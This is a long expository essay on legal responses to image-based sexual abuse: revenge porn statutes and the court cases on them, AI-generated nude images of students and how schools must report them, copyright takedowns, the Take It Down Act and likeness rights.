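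A more practical objection is that the definition stretches the word "abuse" over very unequal acts, from filming a rape to forwarding a nude picture received in a group chat. McGlynn and Rackley accept that these acts differ in culpability and that not every case should be a crime. They include people who forward pictures because a picture cannot reach thousands of viewers without them. Their definition excludes a photograph of a streaker, which is not private, and a picture of someone's feet, which is not sexual because feet are not part of most people's sexual identity. McGlynn's later *Image-Based Abuse* applies the term to taking, sharing, soliciting or creating "intimate" images, a word that the 2017 article avoided as potentially too broad.

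### People who share for money or for fun

Suppose one man sells intimate pictures of his ex-girlfriend to a website, and another posts such pictures of his ex-girlfriend to impress his friends. Both would prefer that the women never find out. If the wrong is harassment, it makes sense to require proof that the sender meant to cause distress, and neither man is liable. The sender's motive doesn't matter if the wrong is a breach of privacy or sexual abuse. Citron and Franks say that requiring malice creates "an unprincipled and indefensible hierarchy of perpetrators". The requirement also helps people who run revenge porn sites, who can plausibly say they only wanted more visitors.

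| Law | Motive the prosecutor must prove | Harm the prosecutor must prove | Sharing for money | Sharing for a laugh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey, 2004 | None | None | Covered | Covered |
| California, 2013 | Intent to cause serious emotional distress | The victim suffered that distress | Not covered | Not covered |
| Vermont, 2015 | Intent to harm, harass, intimidate, threaten or coerce, or to profit | A reasonable person would suffer harm | Covered, with a higher penalty | Not covered |
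| Illinois, 2015 | None | None | Covered | Covered |
| England and Wales, 2015 | Intent to cause distress | None | Not covered | Not covered |
| Scotland, 2016 | Intent to cause fear, alarm or distress, or recklessness about it | None | Only if reckless | Only if reckless |

Legislators had reasons for requiring a motive. The Scottish Government did not want to criminalise people who routinely share images on social networks. McGlynn and Rackley reply that routine sharing causes much of the damage. An intent requirement can also help a law withstand a court challenge. In April 2018, a Texas appeals court struck down the state's law partly because it applied regardless of the sender's intent, although the state's highest criminal court later upheld it. Requiring that the sender know he is betraying someone can protect many of the same people, such as a person who honestly believes that a picture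 came from a commercial pornography site.

### How American courts upheld the laws

A woman in Vermont sent nude photographs of herself to Anthony Coon through Facebook's private messages. Rebekah VanBuren, who described herself as Coon's girlfriend, found them in his account, posted them on his public page and tagged the woman. VanBuren later asked a police officer whether the woman had "learned her lesson". The trial judge held that the state's law violated the First Amendment, partly because the state had not shown why civil penalties would be inadequate. The Vermont Supreme Court reversed that decision in *State of Vermont v. Rebekah S. VanBuren* (2018).

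Vermont first argued that such pictures were obscene. The court disagreed, because obscenity law protects people who come across offensive material, whereas its law protects the person in the picture. People usually post these pictures to shame someone, and a viewer need not find them arousing or offensive, or even know that the subject objected. The court also declined to create a new category of unprotected speech for extreme invasions of privacy, though it thought the case for one was strong. The law therefore had to pass strict scrutiny.

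The privacy argument then helped the state pass that test. The US Supreme Court had said several times that speech on purely private matters receives weaker protection than speech on public ones, and it had never struck down a law that protected a private person from this kind of exposure. The Vermont Supreme Court also pointed to laws that punish unauthorised disclosure of health records with up to a year in prison and of social security numbers with up to five. Few people think those laws unconstitutional, and the court saw little difference between them and a law about nude pictures. That comparison works only if the pictures are private information. The statute was also much narrower than the cyberbullying laws of Albany County and North Carolina, because it defined the images precisely and exempted matters of public concern.

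Vermont's law required an intent to harm or to profit, and the court did not decide whether the Constitution made that requirement necessary. The law in the Illinois case had no such requirement. Bethany Austin shared an online account with her fiancé, so his messages, including nude pictures that a neighbour had sent him, appeared on her iPad. After the couple separated, he told relatives and friends that Austin was crazy and had stopped cooking and doing housework. She wrote a letter giving her side and attached copies of the messages and four of the pictures. Prosecutors charged her with a felony.

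The Illinois Supreme Court upheld the law five to two. It adopted much of Citron and Franks's reasoning on consent, and noted that people share such images for profit, notoriety, entertainment or no particular reason. According to the Chicago Daily Law Bulletin's *Illinois revenge porn law survives high court challenge* (2019), the majority thought requiring an intent to cause distress would defeat the law's purpose. The court also applied a more lenient test than strict scrutiny, partly because the speech concerned a purely private matter. In dissent, Justice Garman suggested that a civil claim against the offender would restrict speech less.

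Austin's case is difficult for anyone who regards every such disclosure as sexual abuse. In *Austin v. Illinois*, her petition to the US Supreme Court, she said that she had shown the images to a few relatives and friends to correct a false story about her. But the text messages alone might have been enough to correct it. Citron and Franks make the same distinction when they discuss Weiner, separating the public's interest in knowing that pictures exist from its interest in seeing them. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Austin's case. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld a similar law, this time under strict scrutiny, that also could apply without proof of intent to harm. Casillas had used his ex-girlfriend's passwords to obtain her pictures.

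Some lawyers doubt that privacy can justify making revenge porn a crime. Bennett & Bennett's *Are Statutes Criminalizing Revenge Porn Constitutional*, an article from a law firm, objects that the Supreme Court's remarks about "purely private" speech come from civil cases. Citron and Franks maintain that the First Amendment sets the same limits on civil and criminal law. But the passage they quote says only that a state may not use civil law to do what it cannot do by criminal law. That doesn't mean the state may punish as a crime everything for which it allows damages. Justice Skoglund, who dissented in the Vermont case, also preferred civil remedies. Mark Davis reported in the newspaper *Seven Days* that she did not think the state should be "protecting people from their own folly".

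The privacy theory can also leave a victim without a remedy. The prosecution of VanBuren failed in 2019, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Vermont Supreme Court Reads Revenge Porn Law Narrowly* explains. The woman had sent the pictures to a man she was not in a relationship with at the time, and the court found no evidence that she could reasonably expect him to keep them private. Nobody suggested that she had agreed to let VanBuren publish them. Under McGlynn and Rackley's definition, the pictures would have been private because she meant them for one person.

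### England moves the offence

The Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015 created the first specific revenge porn offence in England and Wales. It made disclosing private sexual photographs or films without consent and with intent to cause distress punishable by up to two years in prison. A court could not infer intent merely because distress was a natural result of the disclosure. Parliament kept the offence out of the Sexual Offences Act 2003, so victims had no automatic right to anonymity. The offence also excluded images that were private and sexual only because someone had altered them, and therefore most sexual deepfakes.

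In 2022 the Law Commission, the independent body that recommends legal reforms, proposed a new basic offence that would require no motive, and more serious offences for people who acted to humiliate the victim or for sexual gratification. The Online Safety Act 2023 largely followed this scheme. It repealed the 2015 offence and added the new ones to the Sexual Offences Act. They took effect in January 2024.

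A prosecutor now has to prove that the defendant intentionally shared an intimate image without the consent of the person in it and without reasonably believing that the person consented. This covers people who sell images or post them as a joke. The offence also covers images that only appear to show the person, including deepfakes. Victims receive lifelong anonymity in the press because that protection applies to nearly all the offences in this part of the Sexual Offences Act. Reclassification did not raise the maximum sentence, which is still two years in prison for the more serious versions of the offence and for threats to share an image. The basic offence carries up to six months. Only offenders who acted for sexual gratification can be required to join the sex offenders register.

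Victims gained anonymity because Parliament reclassified the offence as sexual. The offence also covers more cases now, but that is because Parliament removed the intent requirement, which it could have done without reclassifying the offence, as New Jersey's law shows. Both changes took effect together, so nobody could tell from a rise in prosecutions after January 2024 how much the new category had contributed.

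Parliament went further in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which made it an offence to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. The offence came into force in February 2026. McGlynn and Rackley, who in 2017 had asked for a law against creating such images, offer an argument that fits this conduct better than a privacy argument based on broken confidences, since a fake made from a public photograph reveals no secret. In England, a man who makes a fake nude of a colleague now commits a sexual offence even if he shows it to nobody, whereas the American Take It Down Act applies only if he publishes it or threatens to.

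## Fake nude images of classmates: bullying or sexual abuse of children

Since 2023, boys at schools across the United States have used AI to make fake nude pictures of girls in their classes. A teacher who learns of one of these pictures may see it as bullying, because one pupil has humiliated another. But a realistic sexual image of a real child is also child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Federal law has long banned such material even when it is fake, and dozens of states now have their own laws.

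The choice of category affects who responds. A school can handle bullying on its own, but sexual abuse is a matter for the police and child-protection services, and a 14-year-old may face charges that prosecutors usually bring against adults.

### The argument for bullying

Shelby Grossman, Riana Pfefferkorn and Sunny Liu of Stanford University interviewed 52 people about AI-generated child sexual abuse material between June 2024 and February 2025. They also obtained records from four public school districts, in California, New Jersey, Texas and Washington, about incidents at five schools. *Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) sets out what the findings mean for education policy.

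Interviewees disagreed about what should happen to children who make or share these images. Several doubted that criminal charges were right for offenders whose brains are still developing and whose motives range from a joke to extortion, and suggested counselling, education or a move to another school instead. Others rejected the idea that these were just "kids making bad decisions" and wanted prosecutions. The sponsors of new state laws on AI-generated CSAM were also divided. One described the incidents as cyberbullying, while another favoured criminal punishment because the crime was an adult one. Some admitted that they had not really had child offenders in mind when they wrote their bills.

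Pfefferkorn advises states to consider defining the conduct explicitly as cyberbullying. Almost every state already requires schools to have a bullying policy, so a wider definition would make schools prepare for these incidents. She is deeply sceptical of criminal penalties for children, and points out that the United States already locks up young people at higher rates than other countries. She prefers measures like the counselling and educational programmes that a few states now require for young or first-time offenders. She uses the bullying label to set out what schools should do, not to describe the whole wrong. She also calls the conduct a form of image-based sexual abuse, and wants states to say clearly whether teachers must report it.

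The study is better evidence of disagreement than of what schools think. The researchers found most of their interviewees through existing contacts, and they spoke to one teacher and no school leaders. They picked the districts from news reports, so the records cover incidents that had already become public.

Illinois has done roughly what Pfefferkorn suggests. In July 2025 it added AI deepfakes to the cyberbullying rules for its schools, which had a year to update their policies. Banerji (2026) interviewed principals there for *How One State's Schools Are Updating Policies to Fight AI Deepfakes*. Daniel Krause thought the change would prevent arguments that cyberbullying rules didn't apply, and added "deepfakes" and "likeness" to his school's policy. Arwen Lyp didn't change her school's wording because she thought "cyberbullying" already covered deepfakes.

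Kristin Woelfel of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties organisation, told Banerji that the rule could just as easily go into another policy. She cared more about whether it named an adult to report to and offered the victim support. CDT's model policy for schools uses the term "non-consensual intimate imagery", according to EdCal's *Survey* (2025).

### What a bullying rule can miss

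Definitions of bullying usually require repetition, but a boy may make or post only one picture. A carefully drafted rule can cover that case. Public Source, a local newsroom, quotes the code of conduct in Pittsburgh's public schools, which prohibits cyberbullying that is "severe, persistent or pervasive". The "or" means that one severe act can be enough.

Intent is a harder problem, as it was in revenge porn laws. If two boys make fake nudes of a classmate, show them only to each other and hope she never finds out, they are not trying to hurt or humiliate her. A rule against making or possessing such images covers this case, but a rule based on Olweus's definition of bullying probably doesn't.

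Critics also worry that the word "bullying" plays down the harm. Schools use it for name-calling and for leaving someone out at lunch, so it may suggest that a detention is enough. Sergio Alexander, who studies deepfakes at Texas Christian University, told the Associated Press that deepfakes differ from traditional bullying because the picture keeps resurfacing and looks real, leaving victims feeling that they cannot prove it false. That is a good reason to take the images seriously, but it doesn't show that teachers take them less seriously when school rules call them bullying. The Stanford researchers found that some schools acted slowly on tips or focused on discipline and neglected the victims. Some interviewees suspected that schools wanted to keep the matter quiet, but schools could have that motive whatever the rules call the images.

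Schools can also discipline the wrong child. In the autumn of 2025, AI-generated nude images spread through a middle school in Lafourche Parish, Louisiana. School officials expelled one of the victims for starting a fight with a boy she accused of making the images (Hollingsworth, *AP report*, 2026). The authorities eventually charged two boys under Louisiana's new deepfake law. The state senator who wrote the law believes this is the first prosecution under it.

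A fight is easy to categorise because staff can see who threw the first punch, whereas working out who made a picture takes longer. If the school's cyberbullying policy had covered deepfakes, staff might have investigated the images sooner, but a separate rule against fighting would still have applied to the girl. To treat her fairly, the school had to consider the images and the fight together.

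### The argument for sexual abuse

Victims' advocates want schools to have less of this discretion. In most states, school staff are mandated reporters, legally required to tell the authorities when they suspect child abuse. In *Pennsylvania cannot politicize child protection* (Romeo and Knoll, 2026), two officers of organisations that support victims of sexual violence argue that this duty should cover AI-generated CSAM even when a child made it. A prompt report lets police investigate and gets the pictures taken down. They quote a survivor who wants the law to recognise "real abuse with real victims and lifelong consequences".

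The police can also find out things that a school cannot. A head teacher can question a boy and decide whether to believe him, but detectives can search his phone and obtain records from the platform he used. Without those records, a school may not know how many victims there are.

Most young people see deepfake nudes as a form of abuse, according to a survey that Education Week (2025) reported. They seem willing to use a stronger word than the teenagers whom Marwick and boyd interviewed, who avoided "bullying" and talked about "drama". Even with a recognised category, 16% of those in the survey who had been targeted by a deepfake sought no support, because they feared shame or disbelief or blamed themselves.

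The abuse category also has drawbacks for victims. Romeo and Knoll acknowledge that a girl may have to tell her story to school officials, then detectives, then advocates, and that each retelling can renew her distress. The category is a problem for offenders too, because lawmakers wrote most abuse laws with adults in mind. A Pennsylvania case tested both the legal powers that come with the category and its definition.

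### The case at Lancaster Country Day School

In November 2023, a boy at Lancaster Country Day School, a private school, sent a fake nude image of a girl to an online chat room that included other pupils, apparently by mistake. One of those pupils deleted the picture and removed him from the room, according to the Lancaster County District Attorney's Office. That month, an anonymous tip to Safe2Say Something, the state's school safety tip line, named a student who was rumoured to have AI-altered nude images of other students.

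The school received the tip but did not contact the police or ChildLine, Pennsylvania's child abuse hotline. The boy and a friend, both 14 at the time, kept making images until May 2024.

Parents went to the police that month. One mother told The Philadelphia Inquirer, in *Two Lancaster students were charged with 59 counts of sexual abuse*, that she had picked up her daughter from school and found her crying over naked pictures of herself. She told the principal that she would call the police if the school didn't. The school received more information in May and reported the matter to ChildLine on 4 June, about seven months after the first tip.

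Detectives identified 60 victims, all female and all but one under 18. Forty-eight of them attended the school. The boys had exchanged the pictures on the messaging platform Discord, whose records contained 347 images and videos. Parents sued the school in November 2024, and the head of the school and the board president resigned the next day.

District Attorney Heather Adams announced charges against the boys in December. Each faced 59 counts of sexual abuse of children, 59 of possessing child pornography, 59 of disseminating photographs and 59 of possessing obscene materials depicting a minor, along with conspiracy and other offences. Adams said the method was new but the effect on victims was "the same as in any case of child exploitation".

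"Bullying" would have poorly described much of what the boys did. Prosecutors said the two made the pictures for themselves to "enjoy" and kept them in a private chat. Nothing in the prosecutors' account suggests that the boys wanted the girls to see the pictures.

### Abuse for the offenders but not for the school

On the day she announced the charges, Adams also said that no school employee had committed a crime by failing to report the tip. She was applying two laws with different definitions. Prosecutors charged the boys with "sexual abuse of children", an offence in Pennsylvania's criminal code. The duty to report comes from the Child Protective Services Law, whose definition of child abuse generally excludes harm that one child does to another.

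The exclusion presumably spares teachers from having to report every playground fight. It has exceptions for serious crimes, which staff must report even if the offender is a child. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2474* (2026) reproduces the list of exceptions as it then stood: rape, involuntary deviate sexual intercourse, sexual assault, aggravated indecent assault, indecent assault and indecent exposure. The list did not include the crime of sexual abuse of children. Staff would therefore have had to report a boy who exposed himself to one girl in a corridor, but they had no such duty when two boys made hundreds of sexual images of girls they knew.

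Adams was deciding whether to bring criminal charges, so her finding does not settle whether the school was negligent. Staff could have called the police voluntarily. Adams urged legislators to add AI-generated CSAM to the reporting law.

Teachers in other states face similar uncertainty. Pfefferkorn explains that "sexual abuse" in reporting laws includes using a child to produce CSAM. A girl whose photograph a classmate has altered took no part in producing the fake image, so teachers may not know whether the definition covers her. Some schools that did not report have since faced police inquiries and lawsuits.

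### What the juvenile court did

In March 2026 the boys, now 16, admitted 59 counts of sexual abuse of children. More than 100 students and parents came to the hearing, which Scolforo (2026) describes in *Two private school boys get probation for using AI*. Victims described anxiety attacks and having to identify their own faces in pornographic pictures for detectives. One said a defendant had shown "fake empathy" to girls who confided in him before they knew he was involved.

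Judge Leonard Brown noted that neither boy had apologised. He gave each boy probation and 60 hours of community service, and barred them from contacting the victims. The probation lasts six months, and the boys must pay $12,000 in restitution, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Lancaster County teens who created AI nude images of classmates* (2026). The money will cover counselling for the victims, according to Downard's *Punishment handed down to Lancaster County teens who made AI-generated nude photos* (2026). If the boys stay out of trouble, the court can expunge the case after two years. Brown said that adults would probably have gone to state prison.

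People who prefer the bullying category fear that treating the images as sexual abuse will expose children to adult punishments. The boys in Lancaster did not receive such punishments because their case went to a juvenile court, whose purpose is largely rehabilitation. Their sentence resembled what a strict school might have arranged, although no school could have ordered restitution. But they also went through more than a year of criminal proceedings and sat in a packed courtroom while people called them paedophiles. Other courts may be harsher or more lenient.

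Prosecutors do not always choose this category, even within Pennsylvania. The Inquirer reports that a juvenile in the Radnor school district faced a harassment charge over alleged AI-generated sexualised images. Two juveniles in the Council Rock district faced charges of unlawful dissemination of sexually explicit material by a minor. Juvenile proceedings are normally confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the charges differed because of what the boys did or because of how prosecutors chose to treat it.

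The admissions also left unanswered whether Pennsylvania's older law covered AI-generated CSAM. The state's amendments on such material took effect on 20 December 2024, months after the boys had stopped, so prosecutors had to rely on the older wording. State senator Tracy Pennycuick, who worked on the amendments, told Public Source that the district attorney had been telling legislators that such images weren't illegal under the old law. A defence lawyer, Heidi Freese, told the court that "very interesting, underlying legal issues" would be decided in some other case.

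### The federal lawsuit

In June 2026, families sued the school and several unnamed AI companies in federal court, as Law360 reported in *Pa. School, AI Cos. Sued Over Deepfakes Of Female Students*. Thirteen students and 18 parents filed the latest version of their complaint on 23 November. The allegations below come from a summary by the news site Bot Mutiny, *Lancaster Country Day School Sued Over AI Deepfake Images of Students* (2026), and the complaint contains no court findings.

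The families allege that in 2023 the school did little to investigate beyond asking the accused boy, who denied it. They say that staff did not interview other students, look at any devices or warn the parents of possible victims. They also allege that an administrator later explained the school's inaction to parents by saying "boys will be boys". If she said this, it would suggest that at least one member of staff saw the images as ordinary misbehaviour, though it would not show that a bullying policy led her to that view.

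According to the complaint, staff were legally required to report the tip, whereas Adams concluded that they were not. The families also rely on another category, sexual harassment. Title IX, the federal law against sex discrimination in education, can make a school liable for "deliberate indifference" to harassment among its students. A Title IX claim does not depend on Pennsylvania's definition of child abuse, so it can succeed even if Adams was right. But Title IX applies only to schools that receive federal money. To show that this private school did, the families cite a federal internet subsidy for schools and a pandemic relief programme.

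The school asked the court in July to dismiss the case. It argued that the tip had already reached law enforcement, because Safe2Say tips go to the state attorney general's office (WHP 580, *School Seeks Dismissal of AI Deepfake Lawsuit*, 2026). The school says that office could have investigated or told the local police, but chose to do neither. The school also says it sent the office its own findings in December 2023.

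### Pennsylvania changes the duty to report

Pennsylvania's Senate voted unanimously in November 2025 to close the gap Adams had identified (Downard, *Pa. bill closing 'gap' for AI-generated child sexual abuse materials*, 2025). That bill then stalled in a House committee. Representative Nikki Rivera introduced another, House Bill 2474, in April 2026. Both chambers passed it unanimously and Governor Josh Shapiro signed it in October (O'Mara, *Pennsylvania passes anti-hazing law after Cheltenham High School football abuse case*, 2026). Romeo and Knoll credit one of the Lancaster victims with suggesting the change.

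Rivera's original bill kept the general exclusion for harm between children but added two crimes to the list of exceptions: sexual abuse of children and unlawful dissemination of an intimate image. It also created a separate duty to report whenever a mandated reporter has reasonable cause to suspect that CSAM exists, even if AI generated it or a minor made it. Under this duty, a teacher doesn't have to decide whether one pupil has abused another before reporting an image.

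The signed law likewise requires mandated reporters to tell ChildLine about all CSAM they become aware of, including material that a minor produced (Altoona Mirror, *Pennsylvania law expands protections against AI abuse, hazing*, 2026). The state's Department of Human Services must then forward the reports to law enforcement. Rivera told reporters that "there's no guesswork in whether or not the child meant to do it" (WHP 580, *New Law Tightens Reporting Rules After AI Child Porn Cases*, 2026). Her original bill delayed the change by a year, but the final version delays it by 90 days, so schools must comply from early 2027.

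The reform lets a school use both categories. Staff report the image as CSAM and can still discipline the boy for bullying, while prosecutors decide separately whether to charge him. But police will hear about every incident that staff know of, including a first offence by a 12-year-old who thought it was funny. People who doubt that such children belong in court will have to rely on police and prosecutors to show restraint.

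### How ready schools are

Nobody knows how common these incidents are. In a nationally representative survey by CDT, 40% of students and 29% of teachers knew of a deepfake of someone associated with their school being shared during the 2023–24 school year (Langreo, *Students Are Sharing Sexually Explicit 'Deepfakes.' Are Schools Prepared?*, 2024). These figures include deepfakes of every kind. Only 15% of students knew of a sexually explicit one, and many of them may have been thinking of the same incident. The Stanford researchers heard conflicting accounts, and some of the people they interviewed had not come across the problem. The researchers suggest that schools may be handling incidents internally, which would make them harder to count.

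More recent surveys suggest that schools are not well prepared. Lucas (2026), in *Two in five heads deal with manipulated pupil images*, reports a British survey in which two in five head teachers had seen someone misuse or manipulate pupils' images or use them for blackmail. Fewer than half said their consent process for pupils' photographs addressed deepfakes. In the United States, Banerji (2026), in *Fake AI Images Are Targeting Students and Teachers. Schools Aren't Prepared*, reports an EdWeek Research Center survey which found that many educators know little about the risk.

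The Stanford interviews suggest that most schools do not discuss these images with pupils, and that many teach about online exploitation only after an incident. Some hesitation is reasonable, because a warning could lead a few pupils to try the software. That objection doesn't apply to training staff. Leslie Slingsby, who runs a child advocacy centre in Pennsylvania and campaigned for the reporting reform, told Public Source before the reform passed that none of the state-approved courses for mandated reporters yet covered deepfakes.

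## Copyright and likeness: treating a harmful image as property

A criminal conviction does not remove an image from the internet. For years, Americans who wanted an intimate image taken down often did best to claim copyright infringement, which treats the image as property, rather than object that it was sexual or nonconsensual. Some newer laws go further and give people property rights in their own faces and voices.

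Copyright lets the maker of a work control who copies it. The copyright in a photograph normally belongs to whoever took it, so a woman who sends her boyfriend a selfie still owns the copyright after they separate.

### How notice and takedown works

A platform that hosts a pirated film can owe the film's owner damages, but the DMCA protects the platform from paying them if it removes the film when the owner complains.

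1. The copyright owner sends the platform a notice. It identifies the work and the web address of the copy, gives the owner's contact details, and states a good-faith belief that nobody authorised the use. The sender also declares, under penalty of perjury, that they are the owner or act for the owner.
2. The platform removes the material "expeditiously" and tells the person who posted it. The act sets no deadline in hours.
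3. The poster can send a counter-notice, which declares under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake and accepts that a federal court can hear the dispute.
4. The platform forwards the counter-notice to the owner. Unless the owner sues, the platform puts the material back after 10 to 14 business days.

Anyone who lies in a notice or counter-notice can owe damages. Platforms must also have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers.

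Congress designed the copyright takedown procedure for works such as music and films, but it also suits a victim who needs a picture removed quickly. She doesn't have to hire a lawyer, find out who posted it or prove intent. The platform has a reason to act on a copyright notice, whereas Section 230 generally protects it if it ignores a privacy complaint. *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) notes that 48 states had laws on intimate-image abuse by then, but that these laws focused on punishing the offender and gave victims little help with removal.

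The procedure also has serious drawbacks for victims. The notice must include the sender's name and address, and X, formerly Twitter, forwards these details to the person who posted the picture. A woman hiding from a violent ex-partner could reveal her address to him unless she pays someone to send the notice for her. If he files a counter-notice, she has to sue to keep the picture offline. American law generally requires her to register the copyright before suing, which means sending a copy of the intimate picture to the Copyright Office.

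Some copyright scholars also object to this use of the law. Copyright exists to encourage people to create and publish, but a victim of intimate-image abuse wants nobody to see the work. An American federal appeals court made a similar distinction in 2015. The actress Cindy Lee Garcia had a small part in a low-budget film, and its producer dubbed over her lines and turned the film into an attack on Islam. After receiving death threats, she asked YouTube to remove it, claiming copyright in her five-second performance. The court ruled that she had no such copyright and suggested that privacy law might suit her injury better.

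### The audit of X

Li and colleagues tested whether X responds differently to copyright complaints than to complaints about nudity. They used an AI model to make five nude pictures, each of a different invented woman, and ran facial-recognition and reverse-image searches to check that none resembled a real person. All the women looked white and about 25 to 35 years old, so that differences in race or age would not affect the results.

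The researchers opened ten X accounts and posted all five pictures from each, making 50 posts with hashtags such as "#porn". They waited at least ten days before reporting anything, to give X time to find the pictures itself. Then, posing as the women, they reported the 25 posts from five of the accounts as copyright infringement and the other 25 as non-consensual nudity, which X's policy prohibited.

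X removed all 25 pictures in the copyright group within 25 hours, taking 20.3 hours on average and about 13 at the fastest. It removed none of the 25 pictures in the nudity group during the next three weeks. X also temporarily suspended all five accounts in the copyright group and emailed them the complaints. The accounts in the nudity group received no penalty or message, although X's policy was to immediately and permanently suspend the original poster of such material.

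The difference is far too large to be chance, but the 25 removals may reflect only about five decisions, because X handled the copyright reports in batches and removed all the pictures of each woman within minutes of one another. The posts averaged only eight views each, so the study provides little evidence about pictures that thousands of people have seen. X was the only platform in the study, and others may treat nudity reports differently.

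The two kinds of report differed in more than their labels. Federal law backed the copyright reports, while the nudity reports relied only on X's own rules. The copyright message was also much longer than the nudity message, which had three short sentences. In an earlier trial, X had answered a short copyright complaint by asking for more information, so the researchers added the legal statements that the DMCA requires. X's nudity form also asked for official identification, which did not exist because the women were invented, so incomplete reports might explain some of X's failure to respond.

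Li, the study's lead author, thinks the law made the difference. "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't," Li says in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026), a University of Michigan article. This is the most plausible explanation, because X could lose money by ignoring a valid copyright notice but not by ignoring a nudity report. But the experiment compared two whole procedures, so it can't separate the effect of the label from the effect of the law behind it. To do that, researchers would need to test a nudity complaint that also had legal force.

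The audit also suggests that X checked copyright claims only lightly. The researchers claimed to own computer-generated pictures, which American copyright law protects only if a human contributed enough of the creative work. They gave invented names and randomly generated addresses, but X accepted every claim.

A real victim of a sexual deepfake usually could not make such a claim honestly, because nobody owns a copyright in their own face. As with the insurance worker, any claim belongs to whoever took the original photograph, so the victim could have one only if the forger adapted a selfie. If he trained a model on dozens of pictures by different people, she might have no single photograph to base a claim on.

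### The Take It Down Act

Li and colleagues concluded that victims needed a dedicated federal removal law, and Congress passed one the following year. The Take It Down Act applies copyright's notice procedure to intimate-image abuse. A complainant has to say that she is the person in the picture and did not consent to its publication. It no longer matters who took the picture or whether it is a real photograph.

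| | DMCA | Take It Down Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can complain | The copyright owner or an agent | The person shown, or someone acting for her |
| What the complaint must say | The sender owns the work and nobody authorised the copy | The person shown did not consent to publication |
| Time limit for removal | "Expeditiously" | 48 hours after a valid request |
| Other copies | Those the notice identifies | Known identical copies as well |
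| The poster's right to reply | Counter-notice | None in the act |
| Penalty for a false complaint | Damages; perjury for falsely claiming to act for the owner | None specific to the act |
| Risk to a platform that does nothing | Copyright damages | Civil penalties |

The new rule on copies addresses a problem that Li and colleagues noticed in an early trial. When they reported one copy of a picture, X left an identical copy online, even if the same account had posted both. The rule covers only identical copies, though, and software that recognises known pictures can miss cropped or edited versions.

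The act also made it a federal crime to knowingly publish real or fake intimate images. The ban took effect on 19 May 2025, when the president signed the act, according to *TAKE IT DOWN Act how to comply as the FTC begins enforcement*, a guide from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. For images of adults, prosecutors must also prove that the publisher intended or caused harm, so someone who posts a fake nude as a joke can be guilty if the victim suffers. The maximum sentence is two years in prison for an image of an adult and three for an image of a child. Developments Today's *A federal anti-deepfake regime is moving from statute to platform enforcement* reports that the first person convicted under the act was a 37-year-old man from Columbus, Ohio, who had used more than 120 AI platforms and models.

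Platforms had another year to prepare, and their duties began on 19 May 2026. The law firm Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) explains that these duties apply broadly to websites and apps where users post material. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces them. It can seek penalties of $53,088 per violation and has opened a website where people can report platforms that fail to act, according to the FTC's *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026). Victims cannot sue a platform under the act, so they depend on the FTC to take up their cases.

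The FTC began with warnings. In the week before the deadline, it sent reminders to large companies including Apple, Meta, TikTok and X (ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*). Just after the deadline, it wrote to 12 companies that offered AI tools for manipulating images and seemed to have no proper way for victims to request removal (GRC Report's *FTC Escalates Take It Down Enforcement*).

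Most large platforms had at least a reporting form by the deadline. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, checked 16 apps and platforms three times between 12 and 19 May. It found a way to report a sexual deepfake on all of them except Apple's App Store. Some forms were hard to find. Bluesky put the option under "Adult content" and seemed to require an account, which a victim might not have.

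The audit of X showed that having a complaint form does not guarantee removal. X now has a separate form for complaints under the act, and people without an account can use it too. In its help page *US Take It Down Act*, X promises to remove reported material that breaks its rules within 48 hours and to tell the complainant the outcome. Repeating the 2024 audit with this form would test whether nudity complaints succeed when they are backed by law.

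Even if X keeps its promise, victims still have to find the pictures. Li told Hindi that they must search for their own abuse, document it, report it, check that it is gone, and start again when it appears on another site. Victims also cannot report images they never see, and Indicator points out that many sexual deepfakes circulate in private groups, often in messages that disappear.

### The risk of false complaints

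The features that help victims also help people who want to remove lawful material. Riana Pfefferkorn, who recommended a bullying rule in her research on schools and deepfakes, told Indicator that the act encourages platforms to "shoot first, ask questions never". A platform has only 48 hours to decide. It risks a large penalty if it wrongly leaves a picture online, but the act protects it from liability if it removes a lawful picture in good faith, so deleting is the cautious choice.

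Pfefferkorn worries that people will file false complaints against transgender people, sex workers who willingly published their own pictures, and political speech that the government dislikes. Critics can point to President Trump's remark to Congress in 2025: "I'm going to use that bill for myself too". She also expects uneven enforcement, with little risk for platforms close to the administration, particularly X.

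The main reply is that a platform can restore a picture it removed wrongly, but it cannot make people forget an intimate picture they have already seen. The act also covers a much narrower range of material than copyright does, and complainants must sign their requests and give contact details. Meta told Indicator that it supports the act and had complied for several months before the deadline.

This reply justifies removing a picture before hearing from the poster, but it doesn't justify denying the poster the chance to object afterwards that copyright law provides. Copying the counter-notice, though, would let an abuser lie and get the picture restored unless his victim sued. A better safeguard would be a prompt review by someone independent of the platform, with the picture kept offline until the reviewer decides. Penalties for lying may not be enough on their own. The copyright reports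 in the X audit included the declaration under penalty of perjury, and X removed the pictures without finding out that the complainants did not exist.

### Rights in one's own likeness

The Take It Down Act covers only intimate images. It doesn't help a singer whose cloned voice appears on a song she never recorded, or a politician whose face appears in a false advertisement. Likeness laws can cover such cases because they give people control over realistic copies of their face or voice, sexual or not.

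In the United States, likeness rights developed around the commercial value of fame. In 1953, a federal appeals court recognised what it called a "right of publicity" in a dispute between two chewing-gum companies over the use of baseball players' photographs. It reasoned that famous people would feel deprived if they could not charge for the use of their pictures. Many states still protect likeness mainly against commercial use.

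In 2024, Tennessee's ELVIS Act (short for Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security) added voices to the state's existing property right in a person's name, photograph and likeness. The right belongs to everyone, famous or not. A person can now be liable for knowingly making someone's voice or likeness available to the public without permission, even if they don't use it to advertise anything. The act also lets a record company sue on behalf of an artist it has under exclusive contract.

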